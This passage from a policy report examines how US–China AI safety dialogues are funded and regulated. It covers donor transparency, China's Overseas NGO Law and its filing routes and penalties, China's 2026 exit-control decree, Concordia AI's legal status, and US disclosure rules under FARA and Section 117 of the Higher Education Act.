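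The best evidence of how Chinese participants feel when safety and competition are raised together comes from Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, whose department took part in unofficial talks with Americans that month. In his essay, Amodei had wanted any slowdown to preserve the American lead over China, partly by limiting Chinese access to advanced chips. Xiao told Olcott, Leahy and colleagues that Chinese experts were worried and disappointed, according to *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, their *Financial Times* report, which appeared in Arabic in *Al Bayan*. She said the experts had hoped to manage the risks together with the United States, and the essay made it seem there was less room for cooperation than they had expected.

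Xiao was talking about a company's chief executive, but the combination that disappointed her, shared safety alongside export controls, also appears in Open Philanthropy's grants. It is reasonable to infer that some Chinese experts feel similarly about the donor. Even so, Chinese scientists helped to convene IDAIS and have kept attending meetings that Open Philanthropy's grantee runs.

### Looking for a front among the known donors

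The CIA's paper foundations could be recognized by their small staffs, their lack of any visible source of wealth, and income that roughly matched the grants they passed on. None of the largest known donors to AI dialogues looks like this. The fortunes behind Packard, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn are large enough to fund the grants many times over, and all three fund many other recipients.

An intelligence service could still route money through a genuine foundation, as the CIA did with the Kaplan Fund, and an outsider couldn't rule this out from a grant list. But the service would need help from someone inside the foundation, and it would take a large risk to pay for meetings that private donors were already willing to fund.

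Public accounts don't show who paid for the Chinese partners' hospitality or the Shaikh Group's Geneva meetings, or who invested in the China-U.S. Green Fund. The fund's official connections give it much in common with a state-linked foundation like CUSEF, but nobody has shown that the state directs its role in the National Committee's dialogue.

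## China's Overseas NGO Law

China's Overseas NGO Law, which reflects Beijing's suspicion of foreign money, took effect on 1 January 2017. Under the law, a foreign charity that wants to hold or pay for an AI meeting in mainland China must deal with the police, and usually needs a Chinese institution willing to formally back the meeting.

Before China adopted its Overseas NGO Law in April 2016, most foreign nongovernmental organizations there worked in a legal gray area, according to ChinaFile's *The Origins of China's New Law on Foreign NGOs* (2017). Many never registered and operated through local partners, while others registered as businesses. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, replaced these arrangements with a single law. NPC Observer, a site that tracks Chinese legislation, records 147 votes for the law and one against on its *Foreign NGO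 Law* page. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, was the law's main drafter and now enforces it.

The law has barely changed. NPC Observer's page, dated August 2025, lists one amendment. It came in November 2017 in a package that amended eleven laws, according to the amended text, the NPC Standing Committee's *Administration of Domestic Activities of Overseas Non-governmental Organizations* (2017). The change concerned the qualifications of accountants. The legislature's agenda for this year, the NPC Standing Committee's *2026 NPCSC Legislative Plan* (2026), as revised in April, contains 34 bills for deliberation, none of which would amend this law.

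### Who the law covers

The NPC Standing Committee's *Administration of Activities of Overseas Nongovernmental Organizations in the Mainland of China* (2016; English translation published by the Beijing police) defines overseas NGOs as foundations, social groups, think tanks and other nonprofit, nongovernmental organizations legally established outside the mainland. The Safe AI Forum, Brookings and the Packard Foundation all fit. So does a Hong Kong foundation such as CUSEF, because the law treats only the mainland as domestic. Foreign companies and government agencies don't, so a meeting that OpenAI or Singapore's IMDA organized in Beijing would fall under other rules.

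Overseas NGOs may work in fields such as the economy, education, science, health and environmental protection. The law does not list diplomacy or security, so an organizer would probably describe an AI safety dialogue as science or education. That description fits a meeting of computer scientists more easily than one on AI and national security.

An NGO can't avoid the law by staying outside China and paying someone there to do the work. *Overseas NGO Law FAQs* (2016), a blog guide from the month after the law passed, warned that collaborating with or funding any Chinese institution or individual could fall under it.

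### The two lawful routes

An overseas NGO may operate in mainland China only by registering a representative office or by carrying out a temporary activity with a Chinese partner unit.

To open an office, an NGO must have been active abroad for more than two years. It also needs the approval of a supervisory body, a Chinese government department or official organization that takes responsibility for its work. It must choose this body from a list the police publish. Once approved, it has 30 days to apply to the police, who have 60 days to decide. Every December the office must give its supervisory body a plan for the next year's projects and spending, and it must publish an audited report each year.

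The hardest step is finding a supervisory body. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026) explains that the law sets no clear duties or deadlines for these bodies, and that officials worry about being held liable for a foreign nonprofit's activities. The two-year rule is an obstacle for young organizations. If the Safe AI Forum's two years began when it left FAR.AI, it could not have applied before the second half of 2026.

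For a temporary activity, the Chinese partner unit must be a state organ, a people's organization (an official mass body such as the trade union federation), a public institution (a category that includes state universities and research institutes) or a social organization (a registered nonprofit). Companies do not qualify. The partner, not the foreign NGO, submits the documents to the local police at least 15 days before the activity begins. The activity can last up to a year, and the partner has to file again to extend it.

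The documents include proof that the NGO legally exists, its written agreement with the partner, the activity's name, purpose, place and duration, and evidence of the costs and the source of funding. The Chinese police may therefore know more about who pays for a dialogue than the public does. A project that relies on a fiscal sponsor would have trouble providing the proof of legal existence. Any filing for the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing would presumably have had to name FAR.AI, the Safe AI Forum's sponsor, as the overseas NGO.

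Filing differs little from asking for permission. The partner must first get any approvals Chinese rules require for the event and attach them to the filing. If the police think the activity breaks the law's general prohibitions, they must tell the partner to stop it immediately.

### Money, prohibitions and penalties

An overseas NGO with a registered office in mainland China must manage all its money for use in the mainland through the office's bank account. An NGO carrying out a temporary activity must use its Chinese partner's account, and the partner must keep separate books for the money and spend it only on that activity. Neither side may pay or receive funds for the activity in any other way. An American organizer who paid a Beijing hotel with a credit card from their US office, or gave a Chinese speaker an honorarium in cash, would probably be breaking the rule.

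The NGO can't raise donations or recruit members in mainland China. It can't carry out or fund political or for-profit activities, or illegally carry out or fund religious ones. It must not threaten China's unity or security or harm its "national and social interests". The law doesn't define political activity. A joint statement that asks both governments to regulate AI might count as political in some countries, but the Chinese officials who received the IDAIS statements evidently did not treat them as criminal.

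Article 9 matters most to donors. It prohibits an NGO that has neither registered nor filed from entrusting or funding any organization or individual to act for it in the mainland, openly or covertly. Article 32 prohibits Chinese organizations and individuals from accepting such an arrangement. The law therefore prevents such an NGO from funding a Chinese expert's work in the simplest way, by sending the expert a grant.

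The penalties depend on the violation:

| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Using the wrong bank account, going beyond the stated activity or refusing an inspection | Warning or order to stop, and confiscation of illegal gains; in serious cases, loss of registration or a ban on the activity |
| Acting without registering or filing, or funding someone else to do so | Ban, confiscation and a warning; in serious cases, up to 10 days' detention for those directly responsible |
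| Funding political activity, illegally obtaining state secrets or otherwise endangering national security | Loss of registration or a ban on the activity, and up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the act is a crime |

Chinese people and institutions that knowingly cooperate with an NGO that has not made the required filing face the same penalties as the NGO. An NGO that loses its registration or has its activity banned can't return for five years, and the ministry can exclude the worst offenders permanently. The police can enter the venue, copy documents, examine bank accounts and order foreigners to leave the country.

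A professor who agrees to help an American nonprofit risks ten days' detention, which is short by Chinese standards, while the donor in California risks very little. The professor therefore has good reason to be more cautious than the donor.

### Exchanges between universities

Under Article 53, foreign schools, hospitals, natural science and engineering research institutes, and academic organizations that cooperate with their Chinese counterparts follow "relevant regulations of the State" instead of the two routes. The article doesn't identify these regulations. The general prohibitions still apply, so a university exchange may not threaten national security or fund political activity.

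The exception clearly covers a joint workshop between Berkeley's and Tsinghua's computer science departments. It is less clear whether it covers Brookings, which does academic research but is a think tank, and the law's definition of overseas NGOs names think tanks. The wording also favors technical work. A nonprofit laboratory that tests AI models might qualify as an engineering research institute, while an AI governance institute would have to argue that it is an academic organization.

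Chinese universities seem to consider the law relevant to them. Peking University's research office, for example, posts the NPC Standing Committee's text of the law in its section on managing international scientific cooperation. A university can also act as the Chinese partner unit for a temporary activity, so its staff may have to work out which rules apply to each event.

### A three-day meeting in Beijing

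Suppose an American nonprofit wants to hold a three-day AI safety meeting for forty people in Beijing, from 16 to 18 June. It has no office in China, and registering one for a single meeting would be far too slow. At the prices in the sample budget for a third country, the hotel, venue, meals and interpreters would cost $100,000. A temporary activity would work roughly like this:

1. The nonprofit finds a partner, such as a public university in Beijing. This might take months, because no institution has to agree.
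2. They sign an agreement on the purpose of the meeting, the budget and the division of work. The nonprofit should insist on a clause about refunds.
3. The university gets the approvals it needs from its own leaders and any authorities above them. The nonprofit has no part in this and may not learn what anyone objected to.
4. The university files the documents with the Beijing police by 1 June.
5. The nonprofit sends the $100,000 to the university's bank account, where the university keeps separate books for it. The nonprofit can probably still buy its American guests' tickets and pay its own staff at home, since that money isn't for use in the mainland.
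6. The meeting takes place under the name on the filing.
7. By 18 July, both organizations report to the police on what they did and how they spent the money.

If the police stopped the meeting the day before it began, the $100,000 would be in the university's account and the nonprofit would need the refund clause to get it back. The nonprofit could also lose what it paid for any flights it couldn't cancel.

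Alternatively, the nonprofit could give the money to an American university that organizes the meeting with a Chinese one under Article 53. The two universities would then control the money and the program, leaving the donor little say. If the American university were only a front, the nonprofit could violate Article 9, which prohibits an unfiled NGO from covertly funding "any organization or individual" to act for it in the mainland. The wording doesn't limit this to Chinese organizations. The arrangement is safer if the universities want the meeting anyway and would plan it without the donor's instructions.

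The nonprofit could also ask a Chinese host to pay the local costs. It would then avoid transferring money to China, but it might still have to file, because the law covers an overseas NGO's activities whether or not it spends money on them. If the Chinese institution plans the meeting and invites the Americans as guests, the nonprofit can reasonably claim that it has no activity in China. That claim is hard to defend if the nonprofit chose the subjects and half the guests. A nonprofit that wants to avoid filing therefore has to give up much of its control over the agenda.

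Since January 2026, Shanghai's Lin-gang district has publicly offered to reimburse half the cost of global events, up to 2 million yuan (roughly $280,000), according to Morgan Lewis. Foreign NGOs that are still setting up an office can also claim this subsidy for temporary activities. If all the costs in the sample budget qualified, the subsidy would be $157,450. If an American organizer accepted it, the meeting would probably lose some credibility in Washington.

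If the nonprofit moves the meeting to Singapore, the law doesn't apply, because it covers only activities in mainland China. The nonprofit can pay the hotel directly, and nobody has to file anything with the Chinese police. But the Chinese guests still have to leave China, and the state has recently given itself more ways to stop people from leaving.

A State Council decree on leaving and entering the country took effect on 15 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), it allows immigration officials to "dissuade" citizens from traveling to countries they consider high-risk, and requires travelers to show that their reasons for travel are truthful and lawful. Authorities can bar someone from leaving for up to three years for illegal or criminal activities abroad that endanger national security or interests. They can also stop people from leaving if they have broken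 export controls in a way that may endanger the country's technological security. In some cases they need not tell the person about the ban.

AI experts are an obvious concern. In March 2026, before the decree, the authorities barred the co-founders of Manus, a Chinese AI startup, from leaving China, then blocked its sale to Meta. Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026), a legal commentary, reads the technology rule more narrowly, arguing that the authorities need evidence of a violation and can't stop people from traveling merely because of their job or employer. Concordia AI's delegation still visited the United States in October 2026, so the decree has not stopped this kind of travel altogether.

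| Option | Who controls the money | Who can cancel the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange between an American and a Chinese university | The universities, under their own agreement | Either university, the authorities above the Chinese one, or the police if it breaks the general prohibitions |
| Temporary activity filed by a Chinese partner unit | The partner holds the money for use in China; the nonprofit keeps the rest | The nonprofit, the partner, the authorities that approve the partner's events, or the police |
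| Chinese host pays local costs | The host pays for rooms and meals; the nonprofit pays for its own travelers | The host, the authorities above it, or the police |
| Meeting abroad | The nonprofit | The nonprofit or the foreign venue; Chinese authorities can only keep Chinese guests away |

A temporary activity is probably the best way to hold a first meeting in Beijing. It leaves a written record of who agreed to what, and the nonprofit keeps a role in planning. A donor who can't accept Chinese control over any of the money should hold the meeting in Singapore instead, though some of the Chinese guests may not come.

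### Concordia AI's legal form

The law assumes that Chinese partners are official bodies or registered nonprofits. Concordia AI, the Beijing organization founded by Brian Tse, doesn't fit neatly into either group. His biography for the Singapore conference, SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), calls it a "social enterprise", and Tse called it an "independent social enterprise" in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview. The Bush China Foundation calls it a startup. GovAI's *Brian Tse*, the British-founded research center's profile of him as an affiliate, calls it "Concordia Consulting". Concordia AI says it attended the 2024 AI summit in Seoul as one of ten academic and civil society organizations.

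None of these labels establishes Concordia's status under the law. "Social enterprise" describes an organization's purpose and doesn't correspond to any one type of body listed in Article 16. China Focus describes Concordia as "Beijing-registered" but doesn't say what it registered as. The public descriptions leave two main possibilities.

If Concordia is a company, as its older name suggests, it can't be the Chinese partner unit for an overseas NGO's temporary activity. It could help choose the guests and write the program, but a university or similar body would have to file the documents and hold the money. If a foreign foundation sent Concordia money to run a dialogue in Beijing on the foundation's behalf without a filing, both would risk penalties. If Concordia is a registered nonprofit, it counts as a social organization and could file as the partner itself.

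The law is much less clear about ordinary business. If an American think tank pays a Chinese consulting company for a report on AI policy, the company could reasonably call this a sale, since it would do the same work for any client. But a police officer could call it funding someone to do research in China on behalf of an NGO that hasn't filed its activities with the authorities. The wording of Article 9 doesn't settle which interpretation is correct, so a cautious company would want a lawyer's opinion before signing.

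Much of Concordia's known work with foreigners avoids the problem. It has written reports with the Carnegie Endowment and a research group at Oxford, which institutions can do without paying each other. Its staff also take part in dialogues and summits abroad. In China it has held forums at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a state-backed event that isn't run by a foreign organization.

Concordia also has unusually good relations with the authorities. Tse says it takes part in national committees on technical standards, advises government bodies, and wrote a framework for managing AI risks with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. These ties don't exempt Concordia from the law, but they make it easier to work with foreigners without alarming officials in Beijing. Its experience is therefore a poor guide to how a less well-connected Chinese organization would fare.

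### How often dialogues are filed

The China NGO Project, run by the online magazine ChinaFile, followed the law for five years. Its *Visually Understanding the Data on Foreign NGO Representative Offices and Temporary Activities* (2022) counted 4,064 temporary activities from January 2017 to February 2022, or about 66 a month, and 611 representative offices. By March 2026 there were 728 offices, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis, and the 62 added in 2025 were the most in five years.

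These totals don't show how many filings were for dialogues on technology or policy. According to ChinaFile's *Temporary Activity FAQs*, the project sorted activities by field using the names and descriptions on the police ministry's website. An AI dialogue could appear under science, education or another field, depending on how the partner described it. Exchanges under Article 53 wouldn't appear at all. The project closed in August 2022, before the first IDAIS meeting.

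A rough upper limit on AI dialogues' share of these filings can still be estimated. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024. At 66 filings a month, Chinese partners would have filed about 1,850 temporary activities in that time. Even if all eight dialogues had met in the mainland and filed once each, they would make up less than half of one percent of the total. The real share is probably lower, because some of these dialogues met abroad or online.

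The ministry publishes the names of filed activities, so a researcher could search them for the Chinese term for AI and compare the results with the known dialogues to see which meetings had used this route. The organizers of IDAIS don't appear to have said publicly how they complied with the law in Beijing or Shanghai.

### Does the partner requirement amount to a veto?

The law gives Chinese authorities several chances to prevent a meeting. The foreign organizer needs a partner, the partner needs approvals, and the police can stop the activity at any time. Nobody has to tell the organizer that a subject is forbidden, because a university can say that its conference center is full or not answer the email. In this sense the state has a veto over which subjects foreign organizations discuss in the mainland, though it usually doesn't need to use it.

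The law requires the partner to submit the activity's name and purpose, but not an agenda, a guest list or a draft of the joint statement, although the police can ask for other documents if regulations require them. Officials can therefore block a meeting about AI and surveillance far more easily than they can control what scientists conclude about loss of control. The partner knows much more about the discussion than the police do, and will also need their goodwill the following year.

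Foreign organizations already depended on local partners before the 2016 law, and Chinese experts would need approval from their employers and the Party even without it. The law added requirements to file paperwork with the police and use a bank account that the police can inspect, and people who don't file risk detention.

Organizers of AI dialogues have published little about working under these rules. The best evidence that they find the rules workable is that they keep returning to China. IDAIS has met twice in the mainland, and the National Committee's delegates and the Safe AI Forum's researchers have both been there since. An organizer could also see the partner as helpful, because the partner deals with the authorities in their own language. A filed activity also has the law's protection, which may make Chinese guests more willing to speak than they would be at an informal dinner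 with foreigners.

The law firm Morgan Lewis considers temporary filings a fairly low-risk way for an NGO to build a record with a possible supervisory body before opening an office. It also sees parts of Shanghai shifting from policing foreign NGOs to attracting them. In Lin-gang, the authorities can act as the supervisory body for economic and technology organizations, which would remove the hardest step for an AI nonprofit. But the firm sells advice to organizations that want to work in China, so it has little reason to discourage them.

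The successful meetings also provide no evidence about the ones that never took place. The Chinese government is willing to discuss AI safety with foreigners, so the subject is an easy test of the law. Six months after the law took effect, ChinaFile's *Six Months In* (2017) found that trade groups dominated the registered offices and that few offices worked in "sensitive" areas. Measuring the veto would require a list of the proposals that Chinese universities turned down, and neither the universities nor the police publish one.

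## US rules on foreign agents and foreign gifts

American law relies mainly on disclosure and does not require anyone to get permission to meet with Chinese experts. People often confuse the two main disclosure laws. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires people who do certain work in the United States on behalf of someone abroad to register with the Justice Department, even if they are unpaid. Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires universities to report large foreign gifts and contracts to the Education Department. Accepting such a gift does not by itself make an organizer a foreign agent.

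### Who counts as a foreign agent

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in response to foreign propaganda in the years before the Second World War. Lawmakers hoped that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would discourage such propaganda, according to *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules* on FARA.us, a site run by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale. The act requires people who work for foreign interests to declare it, but doesn't ban the work.

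Under the act, whose text is in the Justice Department's *FARA Index and Act*, a "foreign principal" can be a foreign government, a foreign political party, an organization based abroad or set up under foreign law, or a person outside the United States, except for an American citizen whose permanent home is in the country. Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Jaan Tallinn would all count, as would Yoshua Bengio, at least while he is at home in Montreal.

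A person is an agent only if they have a certain relationship with a foreign principal and do certain things for it inside the United States. The relationship exists if the person is the principal's employee or representative, or acts under its direction or control, or merely at its order or request. The order or request can also come from an intermediary that a foreign principal finances "in whole or in major part".

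The activities include representing the principal's interests before an American official, collecting or handing out money for it, advising it on politics or publicity, and engaging in political activities on its behalf. A political activity is anything a person intends or expects to influence American officials, or any section of the American public, on US policy or on the political interests of a foreign government or party. There is no minimum sum or audience, so briefing one congressional staffer on the case for an AI treaty would qualify.

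By this definition, most AI dialogues involve political activities, since their organizers want the results to reach policymakers. Founders Pledge, a grantmaker, even calls dialogues "multi-pronged advocacy". Most American organizers do not have to register under FARA because they act on their own initiative or qualify for an exemption.

An agent has ten days to register. The registration, made under oath, lists the agent's staff, agreements with the principal, and money received and spent. The agent must update it every six months, file copies of materials sent out for the principal, and label those materials as distributed on the principal's behalf. Anyone who willfully fails to register faces up to five years in prison. Section 951, a separate criminal law, applies only to agents of foreign governments who haven't notified the attorney general, and carries up to ten years.

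### What counts as a request

The word "request" is the main source of difficulty, because partners in a dialogue constantly ask each other for things. A Chinese professor might ask an American colleague to raise an idea at the White House, and the colleague might do it only because she likes the idea.

The Justice Department doesn't treat every such favor as agency. Its guidance, *The Scope of Agency Under FARA*, repeats its advice from a Senate inquiry into the Libyan dealings of Billy Carter, President Jimmy Carter's brother. It advised that a "request" can't include every argument or attempt at persuasion, because that wouldn't fit with words like "order" and "control". JD Supra's *New DOJ Guidance Sheds Light on FARA*, a legal commentary, says the department looks for some authority over the agent, even if the agent has no legal obligation to obey. In a 1982 case about an Irish American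 aid group, a federal appeals court placed a request "somewhere between a command and a plea".

Lawyers disagree about how much protection this gives. The law firm Covington warns in *FARA* (2026) that a literal reading of the act could require think tanks and universities to register. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, points out in *Justice Department Reveals (Some) of How It Interprets Foreign Influence Law* that courts have disagreed about what makes someone an agent. It worries about organizations like Greenpeace and Amnesty International, which may receive foreign money while trying to influence American policy.

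The department also publishes advisory opinions on particular cases, with the names and many details removed. In one from March 2024, listed in ICNL's *FARA Advisory Opinions Impacting Nonprofits*, the department told an American organization to register even though the organization denied acting at a foreign government's request. The organization had made a request to a foreign government office, distributed the office's material to its volunteers and on social media, and planned to invite members of a foreign political party to meet the volunteers. Dialogue organizers normally make such approaches and invitations too, but most don't distribute a government's material.

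### Exemptions and their limits

The exemption most useful to dialogues covers people engaged only in genuine "religious, scholastic, academic, or scientific pursuits" or the fine arts. It would protect a workshop where American and Chinese computer scientists compare ways of testing AI models.

Nobody can use the academic exemption while engaging in political activities "for or in the interests of" their foreign principal, according to the regulations printed in the Justice Department's *Exemptions under sections 3(d) and (e) of the Act* (2020). FindLaw's *Exemptions under sections 3(d) and (e) of the Act* has the same wording as of January 2025. A scientist could spend three days on purely technical questions, then lose the exemption the following week by presenting the Chinese partner's views to a Senate office on the partner's behalf.

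A professor who gives the Senate her own opinion is in a much better legal position, even if her Chinese partner fully agrees, because she isn't acting for him. But an investigator who finds a friendly email from the partner suggesting the visit may doubt that she acted on her own.

Another exemption covers activities "not serving predominantly a foreign interest". The department interprets it narrowly, and the current regulations explain it only for foreign corporations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach*. This limits its use for dialogues, even though organizers believe that both countries benefit. *From Low Priority to High Stakes* (2025), by the law firm Venable, warns that people working with foreign nonprofits and donors can no longer assume the exemption protects their advocacy. Venable also describes an opinion in which the department considered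 two business ventures that would serve an American company and a foreign one "about equally". The organizer of a dialogue on preventing AI accidents could make a similar argument, though equal benefit is harder to prove for a conversation than for a business venture.

A third option is to register as a lobbyist under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which exempts the person from FARA. This exemption is available to someone lobbying for a foreign company, foundation or private donor, but not to someone whose work mainly benefits a foreign government or political party.

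### Enforcement from 2025 to 2026

On 5 February 2025, her first day as attorney general, Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under FARA and Section 951 to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage". She told the officials who handle FARA to focus on civil enforcement, regulations and guidance. An organizer who misunderstood an exemption would hardly fit her description of criminal conduct. But a later attorney general could withdraw her memo, which didn't change FARA itself.

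In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the Justice Department proposed new regulations, *Amending and Clarifying Foreign Agents Registration Act Regulations*, that would have kept the broad idea of agency. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *DOJ Updates Rules for Tracking Foreign Government Lobbyists*, they would also have made clear that noncommercial bodies could use the exemption for activities that don't mainly serve a foreign interest. But the exemption would have become harder to use when a foreign government influenced the activities or was their main beneficiary. Belinski, Hockeimer and colleagues (2025), in *DOJ Upends FARA Regulations With New Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, thought the proposal would dramatically increase the law's reach and singled out nonprofits among those affected.

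Public comments closed on 3 March 2025, and the department then gave no sign of its plans for more than a year. In August 2026 it announced that it was considering a final rule with many but not all of the proposals. It expected to expand exemptions that companies and law firms commonly use, and gave no publication date, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). On 23 November, Bowman and Ginsburg's *Companies Can Prepare For Likely Changes To FARA Regime* (2026) still described the changes as likely. As far as the public record shows, the old regulations, including the limit on the academic exemption, remain in force at the end of 2026.

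The Justice Department has begun to sound stricter about unregistered foreign agents. On 16 September 2026, a day after a congressional hearing on foreign influence and data centers, it reminded the public that they could go to prison. The Ritz Herald's *Justice Department Warns of Prison Risk for Unregistered Foreign Agents* quotes the department's promise not to interfere with free speech or let anyone's political beliefs influence its decisions. *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, by the law firm Wiley, says criminal enforcement had been relatively quiet since the previous year.

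Prosecutions continued in 2026. In May, Eileen Wang, the mayor of Arcadia, California, pleaded guilty under Section 951 to running a news website at the direction of Chinese officials. The same month, a jury in Miami convicted the former congressman David Rivera of secretly lobbying for Venezuela's government. Neither case much resembles a dialogue between scientists. *FARA's Future*, an article by the law firm WilmerHale on Mondaq, covers both cases and says enforcement may increase further where foreign governments are involved.

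The prosecution of Sue Mi Terry comes closer. Terry, a former CIA analyst and White House official, had worked on Korea policy at several Washington think tanks. In July 2024 prosecutors charged her with failing to register as an agent of South Korea. They alleged that its intelligence officers had given her luxury handbags, a coat and expensive meals, and had put about $37,000 into an account at the think tank that employed her. According to the indictment, after an off-the-record meeting with the secretary of state in June 2022, she got into a South Korean official's car and let him photograph her notes.

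Participants in unofficial dialogues also take notes, eat with foreign officials and pass on what they have heard. But most of them brief their own government, and nobody has suggested that this makes them foreign agents. A think tank may not know that a modest gift to its research program comes with private instructions to one of its analysts.

A trial would have shown how a jury applies FARA to a policy expert who may simply have agreed with a friendly government. But two weeks before jury selection, prosecutors agreed to postpone the case for 12 months, then drop it if Terry complies with conditions, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *DOJ Defers Prosecution In Sue Mi Terry Case* (2026). She didn't have to admit guilt, but she must, among other things, avoid South Korean intelligence officers and refuse any gift worth more than $100 from a foreign government.

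### Foreign gifts to universities

Section 117, in force since 1986, applies to colleges and universities that receive federal money. They must report gifts from and contracts with a single foreign source when the combined value is $250,000 or more in a calendar year. Reports are due every January and July.

The law requires disclosure but doesn't prohibit partnerships. A university's public report needs to include only the total and the country for money from a private foreign source. Universities list money from foreign governments separately and give more details of gifts with conditions, such as money to establish a research center.

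In April 2025 President Trump ordered the education secretary to enforce Section 117 vigorously. The department opened investigations of Harvard, Berkeley, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan. In January 2026 it launched a new reporting website, and in February the State Department agreed to help with investigations, according to National Law Review's *Section 117 Enforcement for Colleges and Universities*. Education officials have also said they will share the reports with other agencies, including the Justice Department, according to National Law Review's *University Counsel Should Be Thinking About Foreign Influence Risks Holistically* (2026). A foreign-gift report could therefore start an investigation under the foreign-agent law.

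The new cases most relevant to dialogues began in September 2026, when the two departments announced investigations of Duke University and the University of North Dakota. Officials accused the universities of late and incomplete disclosure, and of describing at least one foreign government partner as nongovernmental. The Duke investigation concerns its partnership with Wuhan University, which a Chinese defense agency helps manage, according to JNS's *Trump admin probing Duke, University of North Dakota over funding disclosures*. Officials also wanted tax records, agreements on students and staff, and information about foreign recruitment programs. An American university that runs a dialogue with Tsinghua, a state university, could easily make the same mistake if it thought of its partner as a group of independent scholars.

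Universities and the Education Department are fighting over whether to publish foreign donors' names. Universities had given the department the names for six years after it promised in writing to keep them confidential. In July 2026 it published 92 of them and planned to publish more in October. The Association of American Universities sued, and Judge Tanya Chutkan temporarily blocked further publication of names from its members, according to PJ Media's *Universities Report Billions From Abroad. Now the Fight Is Over the Names* (2026). She thought the association was likely to show that the change of policy was arbitrary. In November the association won a longer-lasting order, as NASFAA's *AAU Wins Preliminary Injunction and Stay in Lawsuit* reports. *Judge Blocks Education Department From Releasing Names of Top Foreign Donors* (McClallen, 2026) covers the decision for a conservative outlet.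 The order doesn't keep the names from investigators, because the department still has them.

Readers would learn little about a dialogue even from the published totals. In May 2026 the department's website showed more than $72 billion in foreign gifts and contracts, including $6.8 billion from China. Users couldn't see what the money was for or easily sort it by year, according to Higher Ed Dive's *A new site tracks foreign gifts to colleges*. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents universities, called this "more an attempt to embarrass our institutions" than transparency. The department replied that universities worried about embarrassment should look at where their money comes from.

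Congress may pass the DETERRENT Act, which would lower the threshold at which universities must report foreign gifts and contracts to $50,000, and to the first dollar if they come from a "country of concern" such as China, according to Senator Tillis's office (*The DETERRENT Act*). Universities would also need a waiver from the education secretary before signing a contract with a partner in such a country. Supporters on the House Education and Workforce Committee (2025) say the bill closes loopholes and strengthens enforcement. An opponent objected in the House debate that universities would have to report even "a cup of coffee or a doughnut" (Congressional Record, 2025). The waiver requirement would probably matter more than the reporting of small gifts, because the secretary could refuse the waiver.

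The House passed the DETERRENT Act in March 2025 by 241 votes to 169. The bill was still in the Senate in May 2026, when 26 organizations urged Congress to pass it (ISGAP, *Coalition of 26 Major Organizations Urges Congress to Pass the DETERRENT Act*, 2026). There is no sign that the Senate has voted on it since. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

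### Why think tanks fall outside Section 117

Section 117 covers accredited institutions that offer degrees or similar programs and receive federal support. Brookings and the Safe AI Forum award no degrees, so they don't have to report foreign funding of any size to the Education Department. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology is part of Georgetown, so its foreign gifts count toward the university's total. The RAND Corporation is harder to classify because it is a research organization with its own graduate school.

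A think tank must file Form 990, whose public copy usually omits donors' names, foreign or American. If it spends more than $10,000 on activities abroad, it must also report that spending by region. A meeting in Beijing would appear under East Asia and the Pacific, probably without mention of AI or the Chinese partner.

Witnesses from outside government who testify before a House committee must also disclose recent foreign government grants and contracts related to the subject, including those of an organization they represent. In October 2020 the State Department asked think tanks to publish such funding on their websites but did not require it. A think tank can therefore receive $5 million from a foreign ministry without the public learning about it, while a university has to report $250,000.

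### A Chinese partner pays for the hotel

An American university might hold the forty-person meeting from the sample budget with a Chinese university that pays for the rooms. Accepting the rooms wouldn't by itself make the Americans agents under FARA, because they would also need to act at the Chinese university's request. If the meeting is in Beijing, FARA wouldn't apply in any case, because it covers activities within the United States. If the Chinese university pays for a meeting in California, the academic exemption should cover the discussions, unless the hosts also lobby for that university.

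Whether Section 117 applies depends on the total the university receives from that partner during the year. Half the group's rooms would cost $28,000, and the hotel, venue and meals for everyone would cost $80,000. The table also includes a case in which the same partner has a $200,000 research contract with the university. The last column replaces the Chinese partner with one in Singapore.

| Partner's contribution | Reportable now | Under the DETERRENT Act, Chinese partner | Under the DETERRENT Act, Singaporean partner |
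|---|---|---|---|
| $28,000 for rooms | No | Yes | No |
| $80,000 for hotel, venue and meals | No | Yes | Yes |
| $80,000, plus a $200,000 research contract | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without the contract, the university would need four such $80,000 contributions in a year to reach the current threshold. The professors running the dialogue may not know about the contract, so universities' lawyers recommend keeping a central record of foreign money.

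It's debatable whether hotel rooms count as gifts. Section 117 defines a gift as money or property, and here the Chinese partner pays the hotel and gives the American university neither. A lawyer could argue that the guests, not the university, received the benefit. A cautious university would probably still report the rooms if it was near the reporting threshold, since an unnecessary entry is less trouble than an investigation.

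### A think tank takes a ministry's grant

If a European foreign ministry gives an American think tank $200,000 for a dialogue with Chinese experts, Section 117 doesn't apply, and the grant alone doesn't make the think tank a foreign agent under FARA. The think tank probably isn't one if it chooses the topics and guests and publishes whatever it concludes, even if the ministry is pleased with the results.

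If the grant agreement requires the think tank to persuade ten congressional offices to support the ministry's preferred AI treaty, the think tank would be engaging in political activity at a foreign government's request, and the academic exemption would no longer apply. It also couldn't register as a lobbyist instead of as a foreign agent if the work mainly benefited the government.

In 2014 *The New York Times* reported that Norway had agreed to give the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, $5 million for work that included urging American officials to spend more on a foreign aid program. Some FARA lawyers told the paper that think tanks with such arrangements might need to register. The think tanks replied that they decided for themselves what to research and recommend.

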